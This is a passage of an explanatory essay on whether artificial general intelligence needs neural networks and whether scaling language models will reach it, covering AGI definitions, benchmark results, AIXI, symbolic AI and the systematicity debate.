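# Does general intelligence need neural networks, and will scaling language models produce it?

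## The claims in dispute and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. They get their abilities from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The best known are language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have argued for years over whether an AGI has to be built from neural networks and whether language models will become AGI as developers make them larger.

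The argument became more pressing on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Others disagreed, often without disputing anything the model had done. The dispute is about capability (what a system can do), not consciousness.

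### Neural networks and training

Each unit in a neural network does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results along with one further number (a bias), and passes the sum through a simple function f, for instance one that turns negative values into zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2. The unit's output becomes an input to units in the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a large network has many billions of them.

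Training sets the parameters. They start out random. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, which is the amount the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. Each parameter moves a small step downhill:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

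Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, in a network trained on images, early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Programmers don't write these features, so developers understand the training procedure far better than the finished models, whose inner workings remain poorly understood.

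Unlike neural networks, symbolic AI programs apply explicit rules to discrete symbols, as a proof checker does when it tests each line of a proof against the rules of logic. A hybrid system combines a neural network with symbolic components.

### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that prediction is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer. Most leading models use a transformer,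 a type of neural network with a mechanism called attention that weighs how much each earlier token matters to the prediction.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, shows how much a model can learn from this stage alone. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and was trained only to predict the next token of internet text. Yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input. Its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Models of this period gave rise to two ideas that are important later, the scaling law and the emergent capability. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to parameters, data or computation. An emergent capability is an ability absent in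 smaller models and present in larger ones.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than to complete tasks, so developers train it further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a scoring procedure rates each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote or comparing its answer with a known one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token sequences in high-scoring attempts more probable. This shifts the model from producing what people would have written toward producing whatever scores well. OpenAI attributes its model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

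The last ingredient is extra computation while the model answers. The model writes out intermediate steps first, and each added token requires another pass through the network, while the parameters stay fixed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the nonprofit ARC Prize, gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. On its standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning effort set to low and 62.7% with effort set to maximum. The score did not always rise with the effort setting, however, since Astra scored 35.2% with it set to "none".

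"Scaling" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean more parameters, more data or more computation, and the computation can go into pretraining, reinforcement learning or answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training techniques (those applied after pretraining) and from computation at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Pretraining is still growing, however. According to Fried, Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. But a prediction made in 2020 that bigger text predictors would reach AGI was about a different method from the one used to build Astra, so it is debatable how far Astra supports that prediction.

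### Three definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted published definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement, then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the finding that they differed between definitions. Three definitions matter most for the argument over neural networks.

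The most familiar definition of general intelligence is matching people across cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the idea measurable. They require an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is itself not general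 in any meaningful way. That may well be right, but it is mostly an objection to the word "general", since a machine that matched an educated adult at everything would be just as important under another name.

The second definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people do. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer company principles that focus less on AGI. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) cites a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that used a cruder, commercial test of whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

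ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, how much experience a system needs to learn something new matters much more than what it already knows.

Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. Astra, at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. So Astra outperformed people at learning new skills on the test built for the skill-learning definition. It does less well on paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as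 a professional's. The best agent in October 2025 reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Astra's score is 20.8%, according to the benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic, a rival of Astra's developer. A system that falls short on nearly four in five such projects can hardly be said to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Both halves of the example have limits. Freelance projects are only a sample of the economy. On the games, Astra scored as high as 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, and the 62.7% mentioned above when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that stricter condition, and it does not call Astra an AGI, partly because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. But a later model also scored much higher on the games than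 on the freelance projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 97.72% on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and 41.3% on the freelance projects.

Conversely, a system with perfect marks on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure, but no long-term memory storage, would score 90% and fail their definition. It might still do most paid work better than people do if employers gave it the relevant files every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this sort of result, describing their target as human-level AI and leaving "economy-level" AI to others.

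### Four claims that people run together

With the terms in place, the dispute breaks into four claims.

- Necessity: any AGI must have a neural network in it.
- Possibility: some neural network, with nothing else added, could be an AGI.
- Scaling: a language model will become an AGI if developers keep scaling it, with modest changes.
- Timing: this will happen soon, say within a few years.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose an AGI needs a trained network for perception and language, plus a rule-based reasoner whose work no network can do. Then necessity is true, because every AGI contains a network, but possibility is false, because no network is enough alone. Or suppose some network could be an AGI, but only one with a design quite unlike a language model's, perhaps one that keeps changing its parameters as it gathers experience. Then possibility is true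 but scaling is false. Scaling could be true and timing false if the first language model to become an AGI needed a million times more computation than anyone can currently buy.

The timing claim implies the scaling claim, which in turn implies the possibility claim, since a language model is a neural network. The necessity claim is logically independent of the other three. Proof that a program without neural networks could be an AGI would refute it but leave the case for scaling unaffected, and a proof of necessity would not strengthen that case. The human brain, often cited in this debate as a network of neurons that is plainly generally intelligent, supports at most the possibility claim. It has no obvious bearing on whether a text predictor will become an AGI.

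The word "substrate", meaning what an intelligence is implemented on, causes similar confusion because people use it in two senses. One is the physical material that carries out the steps, such as living cells or silicon chips. The other is the kind of algorithm, such as a neural network, a set of symbolic rules or a mixture. The two vary independently. An artificial neural network is arithmetic, so a person with enough time could work through it with pencil and paper, and the chip that runs it could also run a proof checker. The necessity claim is about the algorithm, so showing that intelligence does not depend on living cells leaves open whether symbolic rules could produce it.

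### Where the main camps stand

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is the classic statement of one camp's view, that intelligence amounts to simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Its author, Branwen, described GPT-3's kind of model as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, which is weaker than the scaling claim above.

Some people think AGI already exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. By that definition, scaling language models has already produced AGI, and much of the disagreement with other camps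 is about vocabulary. Musser also interviewed Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two veterans of AGI research, who say today's models do not qualify. Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, and Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be far more compact and to learn from far less text.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays, but he added that success on the ARC-AGI benchmark does not prove AGI. Hanna and Bender reject the question because, they argue, "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology.

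| Camp | Necessity | Possibility | Scaling | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (*The Scaling Hypothesis*) | Leans yes | Yes | Language models are a big part of it | No date |
| Already here (Agüera y Arcas; Brockman on OpenAI's models) | Not argued | Yes | Yes | Already happened |
| Not yet (Goertzel, Bach) | Not argued | Not argued | Today's models fall short | No date |
| Hybrid (Marcus) | Yes, as one part | Doubtful without symbolic models | Not by scale alone | Astra does not prove it |
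| Rejects the term (Hanna and Bender) | Ill-posed | Ill-posed | Ill-posed | Ill-posed |

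## Whether general intelligence must be built from neural networks

The necessity claim is that any AGI must contain a neural network. Some people mean that an AGI without one is logically impossible, which is false. Others mean that nobody could build an AGI without a network in practice, given realistic amounts of time, data and computation. Nobody has shown this to be true. Others mean only that the first AGI will probably contain a network, because the progress so far has come from networks, and this claim has good support.

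### The logical version

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes marks on a tape, and proved that one such machine, given suitable instructions, can do the work of any other. Turing later wrote that "a single one will suffice," a line Nilsson quotes in lecture slides on AI. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in this sense. A neural network's arithmetic is a computation, so another program can compute whatever the network computes.

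The easiest way to match a neural network is to simulate it unit by unit, but the simulation still contains the network. The argument therefore needs a program that gives the same answers without being organised as units and weights. Such a program exists for any network with a limited input. For example, a language model that reads exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, and a table could list the model's output for each one. Nobody could build this table, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, but it is still logically possible. The table would meet any definition of AGI compared earlier that the network meets, because those definitions all concern what a system can do, though some people would refuse to call a giant table intelligent.

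The argument assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, describes the underlying conjecture that physical processes are computable as widely accepted but not entirely undisputed. It mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could reproduce. If that were true of intelligence too, artificial neural networks could not produce it either, because they are computations. The proposal therefore doesn't support the claim that general intelligence requires neural networks.

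Philosophers often also raise multiple realizability here, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in many different kinds of physical thing. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. In *The nature of mental states*, he argued that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, roughly a state defined by its causes and effects, rather than a physical-chemical state of the brain. In the best-known example, if a mammal and an octopus can share even one psychological state whose physical-chemical counterpart differs between them, then the brain-state theory "has collapsed", in a line quoted in *Putnam on identity theory*.

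This is a good argument against tying minds to one physical material, but the necessity claim is about the kind of algorithm. An octopus has neurons too, so it isn't a counterexample. The argument against necessity has to rest on universality.

### A definition of intelligence with no network in it

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, makes the same point from another direction. It is an idealised agent in an unknown world. After each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent out in one line of mathematics. In words, AIXI picks each action like this:

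1. Take every computer program that could be generating the world, and discard those that contradict what has happened so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. For each available action, work out the future reward that each program predicts, on the assumption that later actions will also be the best available.
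4. Average those predictions using the weights, and take the action with the highest average.

Suppose only two programs remain, 10 and 13 bits long, and AIXI has one more move to make. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer, or 8/9 of the total. It predicts a reward of 1 for moving left and 0 for moving right. The longer program predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89 for moving left and 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56 for moving right, so AIXI moves left.

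No agent can expect more reward than AIXI when reward is averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. Hutter and Shane Legg turned that average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. The definition includes no units, weights, brains or logical deduction, though Hutter expects AIXI would learn to reason logically where doing so earned reward.

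No computer can run AIXI. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* attributes this to the infinite number of candidate worlds. The halting problem is a further obstacle because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything, so no method can reliably sort the candidates. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but it could not in general know when the guesses had settled. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he called uncomputability the model's major drawback.

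So AIXI defines general intelligence without reference to neural networks, and leaves open what a buildable approximation would look like. There may even be a reason to use networks for that approximation. Genewein and colleagues point out that training a very large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's kind of prediction, though they consider this argument neither complete nor conclusive.

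### The mirror-image claim about symbols

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, famously claimed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system. This claim is part of their physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out, as a computer runs a stored program.

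Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system, if large enough, can be organised to be generally intelligent. They called this an empirical hypothesis, like the germ theory of disease, and allowed that it could be false. They also saw that it goes well beyond universality, because it makes a specific claim about how intelligent machines are organised.

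The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence still stands, but for a fairly trivial reason. Symbol systems are universal computers, so if intelligence is computable at all, a big enough symbol system can produce it, if necessary by running a neural network as a program. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau as saying that if symbols and signals are the same thing, then sufficiency "is a given".

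Neural networks have weakened the hypothesis's bolder claim, that general intelligence requires symbol processing. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have abilities that cognitive scientists long took as signs of symbol processing, such as producing endless new sentences and learning a rule from a few examples. (The next section covers whether networks recombine familiar ideas as reliably as people do.) A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the networks must have formed symbols internally, and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) does allow "symbol" to include implicit symbols that arise in deep networks. But the more loosely one uses the word, the less the hypothesis rules out, and engineers can't use a version that fits every working system to decide what to build.

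In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023), Rosenbloom judged that evidence from neural networks and cognitive architectures had weakened the hypothesis but that nothing satisfactory had replaced it. He proposed a hybrid. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks describe how it solves them. They add that these networks usually learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, including human language and computer code.

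The history should make anyone cautious about claiming that general intelligence needs neural networks. Networks are now the main working examples of machine reasoning, but symbolic programs held that position in 1976, when it was natural to conclude that reasoning needs symbols.

### The argument from the brain

Neural networks might be necessary in practice even if they aren't logically necessary. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the usual reason, which is that the human brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. The essay concludes only that AGI will "very likely" use neural networks. Other people say it "must", but the brain shows at most that a neural network can be generally intelligent. Networks are necessary in practice only if nothing else anyone could build would be generally intelligent, and a single working example is no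 evidence for that. The brain also runs on sugar and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and nobody thinks an AGI has to, so we need an independent reason to think the network is the feature that matters.

Calling both brains and today's AI "networks" also obscures a difference between them. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning (the training of many-layered networks). Perhaps it infers probabilistic programs. Neurons would then be the brain's way of running the algorithm, and engineers who understood it could write it directly in code.

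Some circuits in the nervous system produce a repeating rhythm. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons wired so that a wave of activity goes round and round. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write one line, y = sin(ωt + φ), which gives a smooth repeating wave without any neurons. If the algorithm behind human intelligence can be shortened in the same way, the best artificial version of the brain might not be a neural network.

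There is some evidence that brains and language models learn differently. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns from roughly 10 million to 100 million words of language, compared with trillions for language models, and models trained on human-sized amounts are much less impressive. But the difference might arise because evolution gave the brain a better starting point, or because the brain is a better-designed network, and neither explanation would help the case for AGI without networks. Nobody has found the compact algorithm that Byrnes imagined. His scenario shows that the argument from the brain has a gap, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

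### What the Bitter Lesson favours

The independent reason for singling out neural networks is usually their track record, and people tend to cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) to support it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first but later holds the programs back. He says the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that make use of ever cheaper computation.

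Sutton's general methods are search and learning, however, and neither requires a neural network. In the essay's first example, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and learning played little part. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat speech as the product of a chain of unobserved states. Deep learning took over much later. Computer vision is the only example where the essay credits the winning side's success specifically to neural networks. *The Bitter Lesson* therefore argues against hand-coded knowledge, and a program that discovered its own symbolic rules by search would be consistent with it.

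Sutton's argument does count against some symbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes him as saying in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports critics' reply that the best chess program, Stockfish, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. This reply does little to weaken Sutton's argument, because exploring a tree of moves is search, one of the two methods he recommends.

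A better argument for networks is that they can guide search. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain. The game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a Go grandmaster, used a network to predict which moves were promising and searched only those. Networks can learn to make such predictions from raw data, on almost any subject, and they improve with more computation. No other method has yet matched them at this across so many subjects. This is a serious practical advantage, but only over the methods people have tried.

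### What the non-neural programmes have achieved

*Generative AI vs. AGI* points out that attempts at AGI through symbolic reasoning go back to the 1950s and continue today. The purest is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. Its staff write down common sense by hand in a logical language. From the rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, an inference engine can conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile. By November 2025 Cyc had more than 25 million such axioms, according to Scientific American. Those axioms and the projects Cyc inspired, such as Google's Knowledge Graph, are probably its main achievements, but it has not led to general intelligence. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", since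 everyday rules have so many exceptions, such as people who don't love their children.

Cyc required too much handwork, a problem Sutton warned about. Inductive program synthesis avoids it. The user supplies examples of inputs and outputs, and the computer searches for a short program that reproduces them. Microsoft's Excel has used the technique since 2013 to fill in a column from a few example entries. Hutter reports that an early research system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so a memorised list of moves would not work for every n, and the system had to find the general rule. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. A language with only ten instructions allows 10²⁰ programs of 20 instructions.

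Researchers now often get around this by having a language model propose the programs. Genewein and colleagues cite two such Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and improved circuits for production chips. These are much bigger results than solving the Towers of Hanoi, but a neural network helped produce them.

Probabilistic programming uses programs that make random choices to describe how some data might have come about. To recognise a handwritten letter, the program might choose a number of strokes, then their shapes, then how they join. An inference procedure works backwards from the ink on the page to the choices that probably produced it. In 2015 a system of this kind, after seeing a single example of each character, classified characters from unfamiliar alphabets about as accurately as people did and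 more accurately than the neural networks of the day. Griffiths and colleagues write that, until recently, only models with symbolic representations could reproduce the assumptions that let people learn so fast. Networks can now acquire similar assumptions by training on many small learning problems. Probabilistic programming is still widely used in statistics and in models of human thought, but the best argument that it was indispensable no longer holds.

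Ben Goertzel's project OpenCog Hyperon aims directly at AGI. It stores knowledge as a large graph of linked symbols. Its programs are also part of the graph, so the system can inspect and rewrite them. Logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks are all meant to work on this shared store. By 2025 its developers had released early versions of the software, but had not reported a result on a broad test that came close to those of the leading language models. Even if Hyperon succeeded, it would not be a clear counterexample to the claim that general intelligence needs neural networks, because its design includes them.

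MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI with no neural network, is a cleaner test. It predicts with a method from data compression and plans with a tree search from Go programs. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a toy version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s in this way, and thought that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. Three years later, DeepMind published an algorithm that used a neural network to learn 49 Atari games by trial and error.

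Neural networks are far ahead on results, but it is harder to say how much that proves, because no purely symbolic project has had anything like the computing power that went into GPT-6 Astra. Hutter made the point that abandoned approaches to AI may have been wrong or may only have lacked computing power at the time. Neural networks are the best example. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates them to the 1950s and modern deep learning to about 2010. Anyone who dismissed them in 1990 because of their results would have been badly wrong.

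### The likeliest route

None of this counts against the modest version of the claim. Today's strongest systems use neural networks, and so do most proposals for what should come next. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI development to an evolutionary tree, where the question is how recent an ancestor language models and AGI will share. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Sceptics like these want to go back to an earlier ancestor of language models, but one that is still a neural network.

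Scientific American reported that in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members who answered doubted that neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and most thought substantial use of symbolic AI would also be needed. These answers give little support to the view that general intelligence can be built without neural networks.

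Forecasts about whether general intelligence needs neural networks should be modest, though. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. The candidates they mention include hardware that imitates the brain's spiking neurons, which would still be a kind of neural network, but a change that can be described in advance is unlikely to be a true paradigm shift.

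### Hard cases

Some systems are difficult to classify, and they show how much of the dispute depends on what "having a neural network in it" means.

Every language model is a neural network run as ordinary code. Calling the program a network seems right as long as one can still find the units and weights in it. Suppose an engineer then makes the code faster by merging and removing steps until no recognisable units are left, without changing its behaviour. If we insist that the program is still a network because it does what a network does, we make the claim that general intelligence needs neural networks true by definition. Defenders of the symbol hypothesis risked the same mistake.

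A brain emulation would be a program that copies a particular person's brain, neuron by neuron. Nobody can make one yet. It would have units and connections, so it would count as a neural network in a broad sense, but its connection strengths would come from a scan rather than from training. Byrnes uses an estimate that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 30 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. On that estimate, the main obstacle is that we don't know enough about the brain. A working emulation would be an AGI made of a neural network, but it would not be evidence that deep learning can produce AGI.

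**A symbolic program written by a language model.** AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication methods are ordinary algorithms that run without a neural network. If a future language model wrote an entire AGI of this kind, the system would refute the claim that any AGI must contain a network. It would still support the modest claim, because people would have used networks to build it. People who say "AGI needs neural networks" should specify whether they mean that the finished system must contain a network or that building it requires one.

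**Some systems attach a neural network to another algorithm.** Examples are AlphaGo, Stockfish, and a language model whose proofs go through a proof checker. Byrnes says that if neural networks can't do something important, somebody will attach one to an algorithm that can, and people can then have an "utterly pointless semantic debate" about whether the result is still fundamentally a neural network.

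Byrnes is right about the label, but sometimes we can measure what each part of a system contributes. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, built a system that answers questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic algorithm reasons about how they are arranged. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task. The combined system needed 70,000, and it reached 92% with only 7,000.

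## Whether neural networks are capable of general intelligence

A pure network can match Mao's combined system if it gets enough examples. Some critics of neural networks make the much stronger claim that no amount of data would give a network general intelligence. If they are right, the possibility claim is false, and no neural network could be an AGI without something else added.

If any computer program could be generally intelligent, a large enough neural network could be too. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943 that simple units can be wired together into logic gates, and enough logic gates make a computer, so a network with hand-set weights could run the program. Critics of neural networks accept this. Their arguments are mostly about whether networks that learn their weights from data gain the abilities that symbolic programs have by design.

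### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known of these arguments dates from 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is productive, meaning that there is no fixed limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. It is also systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
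2. The only good explanation is that thoughts have combinatorial structure. They consist of reusable parts, and the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole thought means.
3. Representations in a neural network have no combinatorial structure.
4. So the mind is not a neural network, though a network might be the machinery on which the mind's symbol system runs.

Fodor called this inner symbol system the language of thought. It only has to build complex expressions out of simpler ones, as logic and programming languages do, so it need not resemble English.

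The claim about productivity is an idealisation, since nobody lives long enough to have infinitely many thoughts, and many connectionists rejected it. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which is much harder to deny. They compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were ready to bet that most animals aren't either, and that an animal you can teach to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

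Reusable parts explain this easily. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If the mind stored each sentence as an indivisible unit, a person could understand one without understanding the other, just as a person can understand the word "rabbit" without understanding "tree".

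The weak point in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is the claim that networks lack combinatorial structure. They had in mind a network with one node for "A and B" and another for "A". Training can strengthen the connection between them until the network infers A from "A and B". But it learns this because the two nodes were often active together, not because "A" is a part of "A and B". It would have to learn separately that "C and D" implies C, whereas a logic program applies the same rule to every such case.

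Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that this reasoning would also rule out combinatorial structure in a network that implements a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such networks are possible, and they do have combinatorial structure. Chalmers traces the mistake to their example, a network in which each concept has its own fixed node. That network can represent John, loving and the girl together only by switching on all three nodes, which doesn't show who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that nothing would change if each concept were a pattern spread over many units, but a pattern can differ according to the concept's role in the thought.

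### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how to build such patterns. His method represents each thing (a filler) and each role as a list of numbers. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a tensor product. The sum of these tensor products represents the whole thought.

Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). For "John loves the girl":

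John × lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

girl × loved one = (3, −3, 1, −1)

sum = (4, −2, 3, 1)

"The girl loves John" is represented as (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two thoughts have different representations even though they have the same ingredients. The network can also recover the parts, although no single unit stands for John. It can find the lover in "John loves the girl" by multiplying each pair of numbers by the role (1, 1) and adding, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. The result, (2, 4), is twice the code for John. Any filler can go into any role, so a system that can represent one of these thoughts can represent the other.

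Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin answered that codes of this kind either cannot support systematic operations or, if they can, merely implement a classical symbol system. Chalmers replied with experiments in which networks performed structure-sensitive operations directly on distributed codes, without first extracting the parts. Who was right matters a good deal for the psychology of the human mind but very little for AGI. If a network achieved general intelligence by implementing a symbol system, it would still be a network with nothing else added, so neural networks would still be capable of general intelligence.

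The remaining worry from the 1988 argument is about learning. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) argues that programmers would have to go out of their way to write a symbolic system that could represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", while a network can easily end up like that. Smolensky designed his networks to be systematic, but whether ordinary training makes a network systematic is an open question.

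### Testing for systematicity

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that neural networks can generalise systematically with the right training. They trained a small transformer on many tiny invented languages. In one, "fep" might mean a blue disc and "fep blicket" three blue discs. The network saw a few phrases with their meanings, then had to interpret a new phrase, such as "kiki blicket", after seeing "kiki" only by itself. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to work out a rule from examples and apply it to another word. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

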